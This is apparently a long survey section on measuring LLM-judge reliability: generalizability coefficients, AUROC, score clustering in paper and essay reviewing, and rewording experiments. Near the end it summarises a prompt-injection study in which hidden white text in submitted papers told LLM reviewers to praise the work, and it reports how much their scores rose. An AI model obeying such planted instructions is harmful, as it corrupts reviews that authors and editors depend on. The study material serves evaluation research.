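The one-way ICC puts everything that changes within an item into one error term. Generalizability theory splits the error by source. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), for example, uses it to separate sources of error in human and LLM scores on a Chinese language exam. To study wording, a tester has the judge score every item under every wording of the instructions, and estimates the variance due to items, to wordings, and to whatever remains. With n wordings, there are two coefficients:

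relative = V(item) / (V(item) + V(rest) / n)

absolute = V(item) / (V(item) + V(wording) / n + V(rest) / n)

V(rest) includes both the interaction between items and wordings and the noise between repeated runs. The relative coefficient, usually called the generalizability coefficient, suits a user who needs only a ranking. The absolute coefficient, called the dependability coefficient, suits a user with a fixed pass mark. A deployed judge normally uses a single wording, so n, the number of wordings, should be 1.

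Zhu simulated a study with 210 responses and three wordings. The item variance was about 1 and the remaining variance was 0.09. When wording had no effect, the average absolute coefficient was 0.92. A large wording effect lowered it to 0.72. The relative coefficient would be about 0.92 in either case, because a uniform shift doesn't affect it.

Repeating one prompt can't replace this design. In a 20-response pilot by Zhu, a judge returned the same scores on two runs, so its repeat reliability was perfect whether or not the scores were any good. In the simulation, a judge with no repeat noise still had an average absolute coefficient of 0.865 because wording affected its scores. Three wordings give only a rough estimate. In that scenario, 90% of the simulated studies produced coefficients between 0.667 and 0.988.

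*Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) varies both the prompt and the model, and argues that any claim about prompts must include their interactions with models. Messing's safety data show why, since wording had a tiny average effect but a larger interaction with the judge.

A constant judge has no item variance, so neither coefficient can flatter it. Both can flatter a judge that consistently measures the wrong thing.

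### Dependence on the chosen items

The ICC and the generalizability coefficient are open to the objection raised earlier, that reliability depends on how much the items differ. The judge from the previous section with an item variance of 3.8 and an error variance of 0.2 has an ICC of 0.95. If the standard deviation of item quality were a quarter as large, the item variance would fall to about 0.24 and the ICC to 0.54, close to Judge B's.

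Zhu measured the size of this effect in KR-20, a related statistic that shows how well the parts of a checklist agree with one another. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, checked short science answers against ten-point checklists. Zhu had built the answers, so the correct verdicts were known. On the 180 answers with usable output, KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, so a judge that made no errors would have received almost the same low value. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, changing only the spread of the answers moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

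Zhu found a similar problem with a version of the dependability coefficient designed for pass marks. At four different pass marks, the judge made the correct pass-or-fail decision for 90% to 96% of the answers, but the coefficient was only 0.52 to 0.74. Even for the correct decisions, it was between 0.54 and 0.68. The coefficient is a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark, not the probability that a decision is correct.

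The objection rules out universal thresholds, such as requiring an ICC of 0.7 on any set of items, but still allows comparing two judges on the same items, as with Judges A and B. For other cases, Zhu proposes also computing each statistic on the correct labels, which gives the value a flawless judge would get. If that value is low too, the items explain the judge's low coefficient; otherwise, the judge's errors do. A judge can match the flawless value and still make errors, because errors that cluster within answers can raise the coefficient. Haiku's errors clustered this way, which raised its KR-20 to 0.522 from the 0.470 that independent errors would have produced.

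### Checks against outside information

None of these statistics can show whether a judge measures quality, because all of them use only its own scores. Suppose a judge scores answers by length, giving one point per 50 words. If the lengths have a standard deviation of 100 words, the scores have a standard deviation of 2. A paraphrase that typically changes the length by 10 words moves the score by about 0.2, so the ICC is above 0.99.

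Exposing this judge requires labels from somewhere else. If the tester has items known to be good and items known to be bad, the natural statistic is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve:

AUROC = P(good item scores higher) + ½ × P(tie)

AUROC is the probability that a judge scores a randomly picked good item above a randomly picked bad one, with ties counted as half. A perfect ranking gets 1. A constant judge gets 0.5 because every pair ties, and a random judge gets about 0.5 because it scores the good item higher about half the time. Compressing the scores into a narrower range doesn't lower AUROC if their order is preserved.

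Because of that last property, AUROC does not detect saturation. A judge can have an AUROC of 1 and still pass every item. AUROC also depends on how bad the bad items are.

Correlation with human scores is the covariance of the judge's scores and the human scores, divided by the product of their standard deviations. It uses the whole scale instead of two groups. Lowering all the judge's scores by the same amount doesn't change the correlation, so a judge can correlate well with people and still fail half the items they pass. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, therefore adds the average size of the judge's errors and a kappa at the pass mark. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) requires a correlation of at least 0.80 and then compares the judge's kappa with the values that human annotators reach.

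For verdicts, a simple check is how far accuracy exceeds that of always giving the commonest correct answer:

gain = accuracy − share of the commonest correct label

If 94% of replies are safe, a judge that always answers "safe" is 94% accurate and has a gain of zero. But the gain can undervalue a useful judge. If 5 of 100 items are bad, and a judge catches all five but also rejects six good ones, its accuracy is 94%, one point below the constant judge's 95%. Reporting the error rates for good and bad items separately avoids this problem. Overall accuracy would have hidden the leniency of Zhu's judge, which wrongly accepted 10.4% of missing checklist points but wrongly rejected only 0.1% of those present.

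Outside labels reveal that a judge is scoring by length only if length doesn't also predict the labels. In Zhu's data, the number of sentences correlated at 0.63 with the correct total, so a program that counted sentences would have looked fairly competent. When good and bad items have matching lengths, the same program gets an AUROC of about 0.5, a correlation near zero and no gain over a constant answer on a balanced set. Some evidence suggests that length has little influence on current judges when they choose between two answers. Norman and colleagues found correlations below 0.011 between verdicts and differences in length for all 21 judges. That result comes from one benchmark and one set of instructions, and other irrelevant features could still influence judges.

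In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges could pick the better of two answers of matched length, using 102 tasks from a public benchmark. They also showed the judges pairs of identical answers, for which the only sensible verdict was a tie. Two models, each tested with a neutral and a strict instruction, never preferred one of the identical answers. With the neutral instruction, the models chose the better of two different answers 82.4% and 87.3% of the time. With the strict one, they did so 58.8% and 79.4% of the time, counting ties as misses. On the identical pairs alone, all four combinations of model and instruction would have scored perfectly.

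### What studies of LLM judges found

Choi and colleagues used item response theory, which estimates a hidden quality for each item and models how likely the judge is to give each score at that quality. Their version, the graded response model, is:

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β_k)))

Here θ is the item's quality, β_k is the quality at which the judge has an even chance of giving a score of k or higher, and α is how sharply that chance rises as quality passes β_k. Each prompt version has its own α and β, but an item's θ is the same in every version.

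They measured prompt sensitivity with C_V, which compares prompt versions by how much estimated quality varies among items with the same score. Lower is steadier, and they accepted values up to 0.10. They measured discrimination with ρ, the share of variance in the estimates that reflects differences between items, and asked for at least 0.70. Their results for seven models include all four combinations of stability and discrimination:

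| Judge | What it scored | C_V | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Relevance of summaries | 0.05 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-30B | Understandability of chat replies | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Whether generated images match the request | 1.32 | 0.94 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Understandability of chat replies | 0.48 | 0.43 |

Qwen3-30B comes closest to false robustness. Its C_V was among the lowest in the study, but nearly half the variance in its quality estimates came from uncertainty. The rating scale is partly responsible. Understandability was a yes-or-no question, and all seven models had a ρ below 0.54 on it. Expanding the scale for another criterion, naturalness, from three points to five raised ρ from 0.57–0.87 to 0.91–0.95.

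Zhu fairly criticizes Choi and colleagues for treating a ρ below 0.70 as a sign that a model can't serve as a judge, even though ρ also depends on the items. If nearly all the chat replies were understandable, we could infer little about Qwen3-30B from a low ρ.

*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies a related model, many-facet Rasch measurement, to 17 open-weight judges and 1,600 news summaries. The model estimates each judge's severity separately from the quality of the summaries. *LLM Judges as Raters* uses the same model in an audit whose hypotheses and decision rules were fixed before data collection. Twelve LLM judges scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, three times each, from 0 to 1000. Eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays.

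The scores for the Portuguese essays were not clustered, since differences between essays and their topics accounted for 60% of the variance. The judges' severity accounted for 17%, their disagreements about particular essays or topics for 15%, and noise between repeats for 8%. These figures imply an absolute coefficient of about 0.60, or a relative one of about 0.72, for a single score from a randomly chosen judge.

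Individual judges were very consistent with themselves. Nine reached a repeat reliability of 0.80 with a single score per essay, and the other three needed two. But their correlations with human scores were only between 0.47 and 0.56. Part of that shortfall comes from errors in the human scores. Two trained people had marked the English essays, and the best judge's error was smaller than the gap between their marks on only one of four essay sets.

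The correlations also did not show large differences in severity. The harshest and most lenient judges differed by an average of 219 points on the same essays. With a pass mark of 600, one harsh judge failed essays that the human scores had passed in 56% of all cases. Correcting its average severity with 100 human-scored essays reduced this to 10%, but 16% of essays then passed when they should have failed.

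*LLM Judges as Raters* also tested whether judges compress scores toward the middle. On the Portuguese essays, the judges scored the weakest fifth 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below. To allow for regression to the mean, the paper sorted the English essays by one human's marks and compared the judges' scores with the other human's. Compression remained on two essay sets, disappeared on another and reversed on the fourth, so the spread of a judge's scores on one task is a poor predictor of their spread on another.

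*The Metanym Game* (Nordfors, 2026) reports a case in which a judge's scores varied too little for their consistency to be measured. Twelve language models wrote analogies and rated one another's on a scale of 1 to 10. Each judge also saw a reference set of analogies with a stated score, which Nordfors changed from 5 to 6, 7 and 8 in separate runs. Consistency was the average correlation between a judge's ratings from one run to another. This correlation was undefined for GPT-4o mini's ratings of factual accuracy because they had almost no variance.

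Nordfors also estimated each judge's factual competence from how closely its ratings followed the pattern shared by all the judges, after removing differences in leniency. GPT-4o mini's estimate was 0.00, and the highest was 0.61. This is consistent with the lack of variance in GPT-4o mini's ratings, although judges can share a pattern that is wrong.

Higher consistency also did not guarantee higher competence among judges whose ratings varied. GPT-4.1 mini had a factual consistency of 0.87 but a competence of 0.10, which was not clearly above zero. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a consistency of 0.31 and a competence of 0.26. Choosing between them on consistency would have favoured GPT-4.1 mini, even though its ratings contained less of the shared signal.

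### Which judges pass which checks

The table assumes many items that vary in both quality and length. Good and bad items are equally common and, as groups, similar in length. The rewrites preserve length, and the random judge draws a new score each time.

| Statistic | Constant judge | Random judge | Length-driven judge | Sound judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small average change after rewording | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
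| Standard deviation, commonest score, ties, entropy | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Kappa between wordings | Fail (undefined) | Fail (about 0) | Pass | Pass |
| ICC across wordings | Fail (undefined) | Fail (about 0) | Pass | Pass |
| Generalizability coefficient | Fail (undefined) | Fail (about 0) | Pass | Pass |
| AUROC for good and bad items | Fail (0.5) | Fail (about 0.5) | Fail (about 0.5) | Pass |
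| Correlation with human scores | Fail (undefined) | Fail (about 0) | Fail (about 0) | Pass |
| Accuracy above a constant answer | Fail (0) | Fail (about 0) | Fail (about 0) | Pass |

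## Reports of LLM judges whose scores cluster

Researchers have published score distributions for dozens of LLM judges, and many of those distributions are narrow. Their width varies a lot, even between judges that scored the same items. The researchers mostly picked judges that were cheap or easy to run, so we can't use their results to estimate what share of all LLM judges give clustered scores.

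### Ratings of answers

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* tested 12 judges that rate one answer at a time without a reference answer. Each judge rated a preferred and a rejected answer to each of 5,000 prompts, scoring every answer ten times on scales of 1 to 5 and 1 to 10. On the 1-to-10 scale, preferred answers nearly always got high scores, often above 8. Rejected answers scored only slightly lower, and two of the larger judges, Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1, gave them averages between 7 and 8. The test included no human ratings on the same scale, so the similar scores may partly reflect similar quality.

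These clustered scores were unstable. When the judges rated the same answer repeatedly, the most consistent judges gave their most common score 70% to 80% of the time, and the least consistent did so 40% to 50% of the time.

On the five-point scale, the judges tied the two answers in 42% to 69% of pairs. The ten-point scale lowered this to between 23% and 48%, but fewer ties did not always mean better judgement. The table counts a pair as right if the judge gave the higher score to the answer that GPT-4 preferred.

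| Judge | Scale | Right | Tied | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1 to 5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1 to 10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1 to 5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1 to 10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

The longer scale raised Llama's correct judgments by 11 points and its wrong ones by 4. It raised both by about 17 points for InternLM, as breaking the ties at random would have done.

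Stronger judges also give tied scores. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) studied best-of-N selection, in which a system generates several answers and keeps the one that the judge scores highest. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5, scored answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 distinct values, and 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt tied. With four answers per prompt, at least two tied for the top score 99% of the time, so the final choice was mostly a random pick among the tied answers.

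Whether scores cluster depends heavily on the judge. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) had four judges rate candidate solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Two Qwen3 judges gave scores that clustered near 10, while two of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models used most of the scale. All four rated the same solutions, so the clustering can't simply mean that the solutions were equally good. Bellibatlu and colleagues, by contrast, found that none of their 25 judges came close to collapse.

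### Reviews of research papers

Some of the most extreme clustering comes from paper reviewing. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) had three models review 50 submissions to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, using the same versions that the human reviewers had seen. The table gives average scores ± standard deviations across papers.

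| Reviewer | 21 accepted papers | 29 rejected papers | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans (averaged per paper) | 5.18 ± 0.79 | 3.65 ± 1.12 | |
| GPT-5 | 7.29 ± 0.64 | 6.41 ± 1.09 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 7.95 ± 0.38 | 7.86 ± 0.74 | 0.13 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.00 ± 0.32 | 8.03 ± 0.19 | −0.01 |

Llama 4 Scout gave almost every paper an 8, making it nearly a constant judge. GPT-5 also scored papers far higher than the humans did, but its scores still carried information about the papers, so a high average alone does not show that a judge's scores have collapsed. The gap between the human averages for accepted and rejected papers is a hard standard for an LLM judge to match, because the human scores helped to decide which papers the conference accepted.

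Fifty randomly chosen papers might happen to be similar. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, reduced that risk by sampling 150 ICLR 2026 papers in equal groups of clear rejects, borderline papers and clear accepts, and adding 15 more whose original versions had survived in a web archive. Human scores averaged 3.4, 5.4 and 6.8 in the three groups, but two open-weight judges, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, gave every group an average between 7.0 and 7.2 when they saw only the text. Alharbi does not report the spread of scores within each group.

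The same study probably contains a case of saturation. An LLM acting as editor read the reviews and accepted or rejected each paper. Its decisions matched the conference's 60.6% of the time, the same rate as a rule that accepted any paper with an average review score of at least 6. Every group's average was well above 6, so the rule must have accepted most of the papers.

Other studies found milder compression. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), ratings of papers from two earlier conferences fell mostly between 5 and 8. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 300 ICLR 2026 papers. All three used a narrower part of the scale than human reviewers, and none reproduced the difference in human ratings between papers accepted as posters and those chosen for talks. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) found that scores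 for soundness, presentation and contribution in fully LLM-generated reviews barely rose with the quality of the paper. It measured quality by a single human review, and errors in that review would flatten any such trend somewhat.

In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) ran AgentReview, a system in which LLM agents play reviewers, authors and area chairs, on 303 papers from three conferences, about half of them accepted. Most of its scores fell between 4 and 6 on a ten-point scale, with accepted and rejected papers mixed together. They conclude that the system can't tell the two groups apart. That conclusion fits the other two conferences better than it fits ICLR 2025. The system's scores correlated with human scores at 0.39 for ICLR 2025, compared with 0.07 and 0.13 for the others.

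### Essay scores

Compression in essay scoring is usually weaker. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, tested five open-weight judges on nearly 40,000 essays from three collections. ASAP 2.0 has a single overall score from 1 to 6, while ELLIPSE and DREsS have separate scores from 1 to 5 for traits such as grammar and organisation. The paper reports the spread for its best judge, Llama 3.1 70B. When the prompt named the traits and the scale but gave no further guidance, the standard deviation of the judge's scores was between 71% and 91% of that of the human scores on all ten measures.

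Marking errors widen the spread of human scores, so it is an imperfect measure for comparison. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares the LLM judges with a second human rater instead. When one human rated an ELLIPSE essay a level higher on some trait, the other's rating was on average only 0.44 to 0.54 of a level higher, because the two often disagreed. The LLM judges' scores rose by 0.14 to 0.54 of a level for each level of the essay's official score. On some traits, then, the judges compressed the scale well beyond what human disagreement would produce. *LLM Judges as Raters* points out that a constant correction doesn't fix this, because weak and strong essays need different adjustments.

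### Explanations, and the remedies that test them

*Reference-Free Rating* suggests that most answers look strong in isolation, so a judge with nothing to compare them with gives generous ratings. It didn't rate the same answers with and without a reference, so this explanation is a conjecture for its own data. The best-of-N study comes closer to testing it, by comparing GPT-5's separate scores for 7,000 pairs of answers with its choices when it saw both answers together. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% and a measure of decision quality rose from 60.5% to 80.6%, so discrimination improved along with spread. But the side-by-side prompt also replaced a 101-point scale with a choice between A, B and a tie, so the gain may not come entirely from the comparison.

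Generosity explains why scores are high better than it explains why they cluster. It can cause clustering when it pushes scores against the top of the scale, as probably happened with the Qwen3 judges in mathematics. It can't explain AgentReview's cluster between 4 and 6, or compression among harsh judges. The larger GPT-OSS model was harsh on ELLIPSE, scoring essays an average of 1.57 points below the humans when given only trait names. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026), a study of clinical scoring, cites earlier reports of judges whose scores cluster at the centre of the scale and avoid both ends.

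Scores may also cluster because judges report only one score and discard the rest of their probability distribution. *Reference-Free Rating* tested this by replacing the printed score with the probability-weighted average described earlier. The table compares the two methods on a ten-point scale. Accuracy is the share of pairs ranked correctly, averaged over ten benchmarks, with ties in the printed scores broken at random. The last two columns give the rank correlation with GPT-5 mini's ordering of 22 models' answers to each of 1,000 prompts.

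| Judge | Accuracy, printed | Accuracy, weighted | Rank correlation, printed | Rank correlation, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene-1 70B | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.40 | −0.15 |

Three of the judges clearly had useful information that was missing from their printed scores. Weighting the scores mostly separated tied answers and did little to widen the range. Selene's and Llama's weighted scores still had a small variance, and all three judges' correlations with existing human and GPT-4 ratings changed by at most 0.01. Qwen3 14B's weighted scores were much more spread out than Selene's or Llama's but much worse.

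Qwen3 14B still encoded some of the information, since a small classifier trained on its internal activations reached an average accuracy of 0.78. Liu, James and colleagues (2026) also found in *JudgeMoE* that using the whole score distribution usually works better than taking the most likely score, but that the best score range differs between judges and datasets.

The evidence on vague rubrics is harder to interpret. In *Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review*, Li, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) had three judges score 1,500 ICLR 2024 submissions from 1 to 10, with and without official reviewer guidelines. Without guidelines, the scores of Qwen3-30B-A3B clustered heavily on one value. With the guidelines of NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, the scores spread out, and the root mean squared error (RMSE, roughly the typical distance from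 the human average for a paper) fell from 3.06 to 2.07.

Li, Ishibashi and Oyamada say that the guidelines forced the model to evaluate each paper in detail, but RMSE can't show this, because a judge that gave every paper the overall human average would have an RMSE equal to the standard deviation of the human scores. Fichtl and colleagues' figures put that standard deviation at about 1.25 for their ICLR 2026 papers. If the 2024 papers were similar, this constant judge would easily have beaten the model with guidelines. The same arithmetic casts doubt on the claim that the spike lay at the dataset's mean, because a spike there should have produced a much smaller error than 3.06. The study reports that its scatter plots line up better with human scores under the NeurIPS guidelines, but it gives no correlations. The prompts with guidelines also explained what the numbers meant (10 for a strong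 accept, 5 for borderline), which the plain prompt did not, and those labels alone could have moved the scores.

Kucia and colleagues tested rubrics more directly, by comparing prompts that only named the traits with prompts that described each score level in full. They measured agreement with quadratically weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement by the square of its size. This statistic mixes ranking with severity and spread:

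weighted kappa = 2 × r × s_J × s_H / (s_J² + s_H² + d²)

Here r is the correlation between judge and human scores, s_J and s_H are their standard deviations, and d is the difference between their averages. Solving for r gives the last column of the table. Each arrow runs from the value for the short prompt to the value for the full rubric. The correlations are approximate because the published figures are averages over two parts of each collection.

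| Score | Human SD | Judge SD | Judge average minus human | Weighted kappa | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0, overall | 1.01 | 0.72 → 0.91 | −0.39 → −0.05 | 0.53 → 0.60 | 0.62 → 0.61 |
| ELLIPSE, cohesion | 0.66 | 0.56 → 0.55 | −0.12 → −0.55 | 0.57 → 0.41 | 0.58 → 0.59 |
| ELLIPSE, grammar | 0.69 | 0.54 → 0.37 | −1.04 → −0.95 | 0.20 → 0.16 | 0.50 → 0.48 |
| DREsS, content | 0.99 | 0.70 → 0.71 | 0.18 → 0.02 | 0.39 → 0.41 | 0.42 → 0.43 |

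The full rubric widened the spread of the overall scores and narrowed that of the grammar scores, but the implied correlation changed by at most about 0.06 on any of the ten measures. For this judge, a detailed rubric seems to have changed how harshly and how widely it scored, with little effect on which essays it ranked higher.

Detailed guidance doesn't reliably prevent clustering either. Fichtl and colleagues included the conference's reviewing guidelines and criteria in their prompts, and Llama 4 Scout still gave nearly every paper an 8. Sometimes the prompt narrows the range. AgentReview instructs its reviewers not to give a 7 or higher before the authors reply unless a paper is exceptional, which probably explains the lack of high scores. The instructions don't forbid low scores, and Teo and colleagues attribute their absence to poor calibration.

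### When separate criteria collapse into one

A judge that scores several criteria can fail to distinguish the criteria even if it distinguishes the items. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues found this on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions, in *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025). Four judges compared models' answers with a baseline model's answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. In one of the two sets of models tested, the average rank correlation was above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria.

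If all five criteria correlated at exactly 0.93, a single common factor would account for (1 + 4 × 0.93) / 5, or 94%, of their combined variance, so the five scores would provide little more information than one. Good models may simply be good at everything, and the study has no human ratings of the same criteria to rule this out. Still, completeness and conciseness should differ at least sometimes.

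A judge whose scores collapse across criteria can still separate items, so this collapse is different from false robustness. For example, a judge that gives a poor answer five 1s and an excellent answer five 5s has perfectly correlated criteria but separates the answers very well. Its scores also have plenty of room to move when someone rewords an answer. However, a tester who finds that the scores on all five criteria hold up under a rewording may be counting the same result five times.

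Feuer and colleagues also examined how the benchmark ranks models. It converts verdicts into wins and losses, counts strong preferences three times, and fits one Elo-style strength rating per model. Before this step, the criterion scores left 26% of the variance in GPT-4o mini's overall verdicts unexplained, and about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning. Afterwards, the fit for GPT-4o mini was almost perfect, with an R² of 0.998. Feuer and colleagues argue that the aggregation hides uncertainty and makes the ranking look more stable than it is. Part of the effect is ordinary averaging, since each rating pools many verdicts and their errors partly cancel, so a ranking can be stable even when the verdicts on single answers are unreliable.

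### Few of these studies changed the wording

Most of these studies measured how spread out the scores were, and some also measured discrimination, but they did not reword anything. *Reference-Free Rating* measured instability only by repeating the same prompt. Its weighted scores are by design identical each time a prompt is repeated, and it is unknown how they respond to a paraphrase.

*Judging What We Cannot Solve* tried two other prompt templates but reports the results only for the GPT-OSS judges. With 64 scores averaged per solution, their rankings under different templates correlated above 0.9, although the level of the scores changed. The GPT-OSS judges used most of the scale, so the Qwen3 judges, whose scores clustered near 10, would have been a more interesting test.

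Li, Ishibashi and Oyamada had ChatGPT rewrite the official guidelines as short instructions. Qwen3-30B-A3B's RMSE was 2.07 with the official NeurIPS guidelines and 3.08 with the rewritten ones, about the same as with no guidelines. The improvement from the official guidelines evidently depended on how they were presented, but the rewrite also cut explanatory text and added output requirements, so it changed more than wording.

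Alharbi also swapped the authors' affiliations for prestigious or obscure institutions, which shouldn't affect the scores. The averages moved by at most 0.05 points, and Alharbi concludes that the judges showed no affiliation bias. But the text-only averages differed by only about 0.2 points between papers that humans rated 3.4 and 6.8, so a small shift is weak evidence of fairness. Adding the papers' figures raised Qwen2.5-VL's averages by 0.5 to 0.9 points and Pixtral's by only 0.1 to 0.2, so Qwen2.5-VL's stability across affiliations is somewhat more convincing.

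An attack by Teo and colleagues comes closest to demonstrating false robustness. They hid white text in 50 rejected papers, telling LLM reviewers to praise the work. AgentReview's scores rose by only 0.43 points, while those of another system, AI Reviewer, rose by 1.32. Teo and colleagues suspect that AgentReview's scores changed less because they have low variance, and their figures support this. Before the attack, the standard deviation was 0.36 for AgentReview's scores and 1.16 for AI Reviewer's, so both systems' scores rose by a little over one standard deviation. The attack also changed the text of AgentReview's reviews, and the score GPT-4.1 estimated from that text alone rose by 1.68 points.

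Even this case shows the mechanism in a different kind of test, because hidden instructions are not a harmless rewording. The other reports show only that judges' scores cluster, which is the precondition for false robustness. Finding false robustness itself requires rewording the items or the instructions for those same judges.

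## Experiments that reword the text being scored

Two experiments from 2026 reworded the text that LLM judges scored without changing the judges' instructions. The judges scored research papers in one experiment and peer reviews in the other.

### Confident and hedged versions of the same paper

Macharla Vasu and colleagues sampled 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, taking 12 accepted and 12 rejected papers from each of the conference's 21 subject areas. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper in several styles. The main comparison is between a confident version, with more words like "clearly" and "demonstrates", and a hedged version, with more words like "may" and "suggests". Six LLM reviewers rated each version separately on a scale of 1 to 10, and a paper passed if it scored above 4.5. That cutoff falls between 4, which the prompt defined as marginally below the acceptance threshold, and 5, defined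 as a borderline or weak accept.

| Reviewer | Average, confident | Average, hedged | Confident version higher | Hedged version higher | Only confident version passes | Only hedged version passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.62 | 3.48 | 20% | 8% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.58 | 4.17 | 40% | 6% | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.74 | 4.52 | 36% | 27% | 15.1% | 10.1% |
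| GLM4.7 | 6.12 | 5.34 | 55% | 19% | 19.6% | 7.9% |
| Gemma3 | 7.24 | 6.73 | 52% | 9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 8.02 | 7.71 | 36% | 10% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Gemma3 scored the confident version higher 6.0 times as often as the reverse, and Qwen3 VL did so 3.7 times as often, but each changed its verdict on only one paper out of 504. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a slightly higher ratio than Gemma3, 7.0, and changed its verdict on nearly a quarter of the papers. Judged by verdicts alone, Gemma3 and Qwen3 VL would look by far the most robust of the six reviewers.

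Saturation explains the difference. Gemma3's and Qwen3 VL's average scores are two to three and a half points above the pass mark of 4.5, and most score changes were of a point or less. Gemma3 gave the two versions different scores on 61% of the papers, but the change almost never crossed the pass mark, so hardly any of its scores can have been near it. Macharla Vasu and colleagues don't report how many papers each reviewer passed, but with averages this high, both models almost certainly passed nearly all of them, although the conference had rejected half.

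The published averages also show how much of each reviewer's preference the pass mark missed. Whole-number scores from 1 to 10 allow nine pass marks (1.5, 2.5 and so on up to 9.5), and the average score equals 1 plus the sum of the pass rates at all nine. The gap between a reviewer's two averages is therefore the sum, over all nine marks, of its net flips (flips in favour of the confident version minus flips against it).

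| Reviewer | Net flips at 4.5 (percentage points) | Net flips summed over all nine marks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2 | 41 |
| Gemma3 | 0.2 | 51 |
| Qwen3 VL | 0.2 | 31 |

Gemma3's total is larger than Claude's. Since almost none of it comes from the pass mark of 4.5, at least one of the other eight pass marks must have a net flip rate above 6 points, most likely one close to Gemma3's average score of about 7. If a conference used Gemma3 and raised the pass mark to reject a sensible number of papers, the preference that barely shows at 4.5 would probably affect which papers passed.

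In the same experiment, Claude Opus 5 also rewrote each paper in two styles that linguists associate with native and non-native writers of English. None of the six reviewers significantly preferred either style. Gemma3's flip rates were 0.2% and 0.0%, the same as for confident and hedged writing, where it had a strong preference, so its verdicts were equally stable with and without a bias.

High flip rates can also be misleading. Gemini 3.5 Flash changed 25% of its verdicts between the confident and hedged versions, but it also changed 22% between the native and non-native ones. When it reviewed the same ten papers ten times each, its scores for a given paper had a standard deviation of 1.24 points. Noise of that size would make two scores for the same paper differ by about 1.4 points on average, which is more than the 1.23-point difference observed between the confident and hedged versions.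 Most of Gemini's flips were therefore noise, and only the imbalance between the two directions of change is evidence of a preference.

### Whether the preference is a fault

The study's detailed results fit a penalty for hedging better than they fit the abstract's claim that LLM reviewers reward confident rhetoric. The original papers had 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, the confident versions 0.8 and the hedged versions 13.6, so the confident versions were much closer to normal academic writing than the hedged ones were. All six reviewers scored the hedged versions below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma3 scored the confident versions significantly above the originals.

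Macharla Vasu and colleagues also edited hedges and boosters (words that express certainty) separately, and had GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini score the edited texts. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered all three models' scores. Removing the added boosters lowered scores significantly only for Claude. Adding boosters to the hedged versions also lowered scores, perhaps because a sentence with both kinds of word reads oddly.

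A reviewer might have a legitimate reason to mark down the hedged versions. All the rewrites stayed close to the originals in content on automatic checks, but the hedged versions scored lowest on factual consistency (0.895 out of 1, against at least 0.963 for the other styles). Removing hedges and boosters before the check raised their score to 0.935, so part of the shortfall came from the hedges. In one printed example, "We therefore evaluate" became "We therefore attempt to assess", which a strict reader could take as a weaker claim. Confident wording raised the reviewers' separate scores for soundness, significance and evidence, as well as clarity.

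The lower scores may reflect a bias or a fair response to weaker claims. The case for saturation holds either way, because Gemma3 and Qwen3 VL responded systematically to the rewording and the change did not show in their verdicts.

### How well the reviewers told papers apart

A saturated reviewer may still rank papers well, so its scores need a separate test. Macharla Vasu and colleagues report an AUROC for distinguishing accepted from rejected papers only for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It was 0.71, well above the 0.5 of a constant or random judge. Although Sonnet 4.6 had the most lopsided flips, its scores therefore depended on something about the papers as well as their style.

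The study fits a curve that turns each model's scores into probabilities of acceptance, then calculates a Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for accepted, 0 for rejected). Lower is better, and predicting 50% for every paper gets 0.250. Claude got 0.215, Gemini 0.238 and GPT-5.5 0.243.

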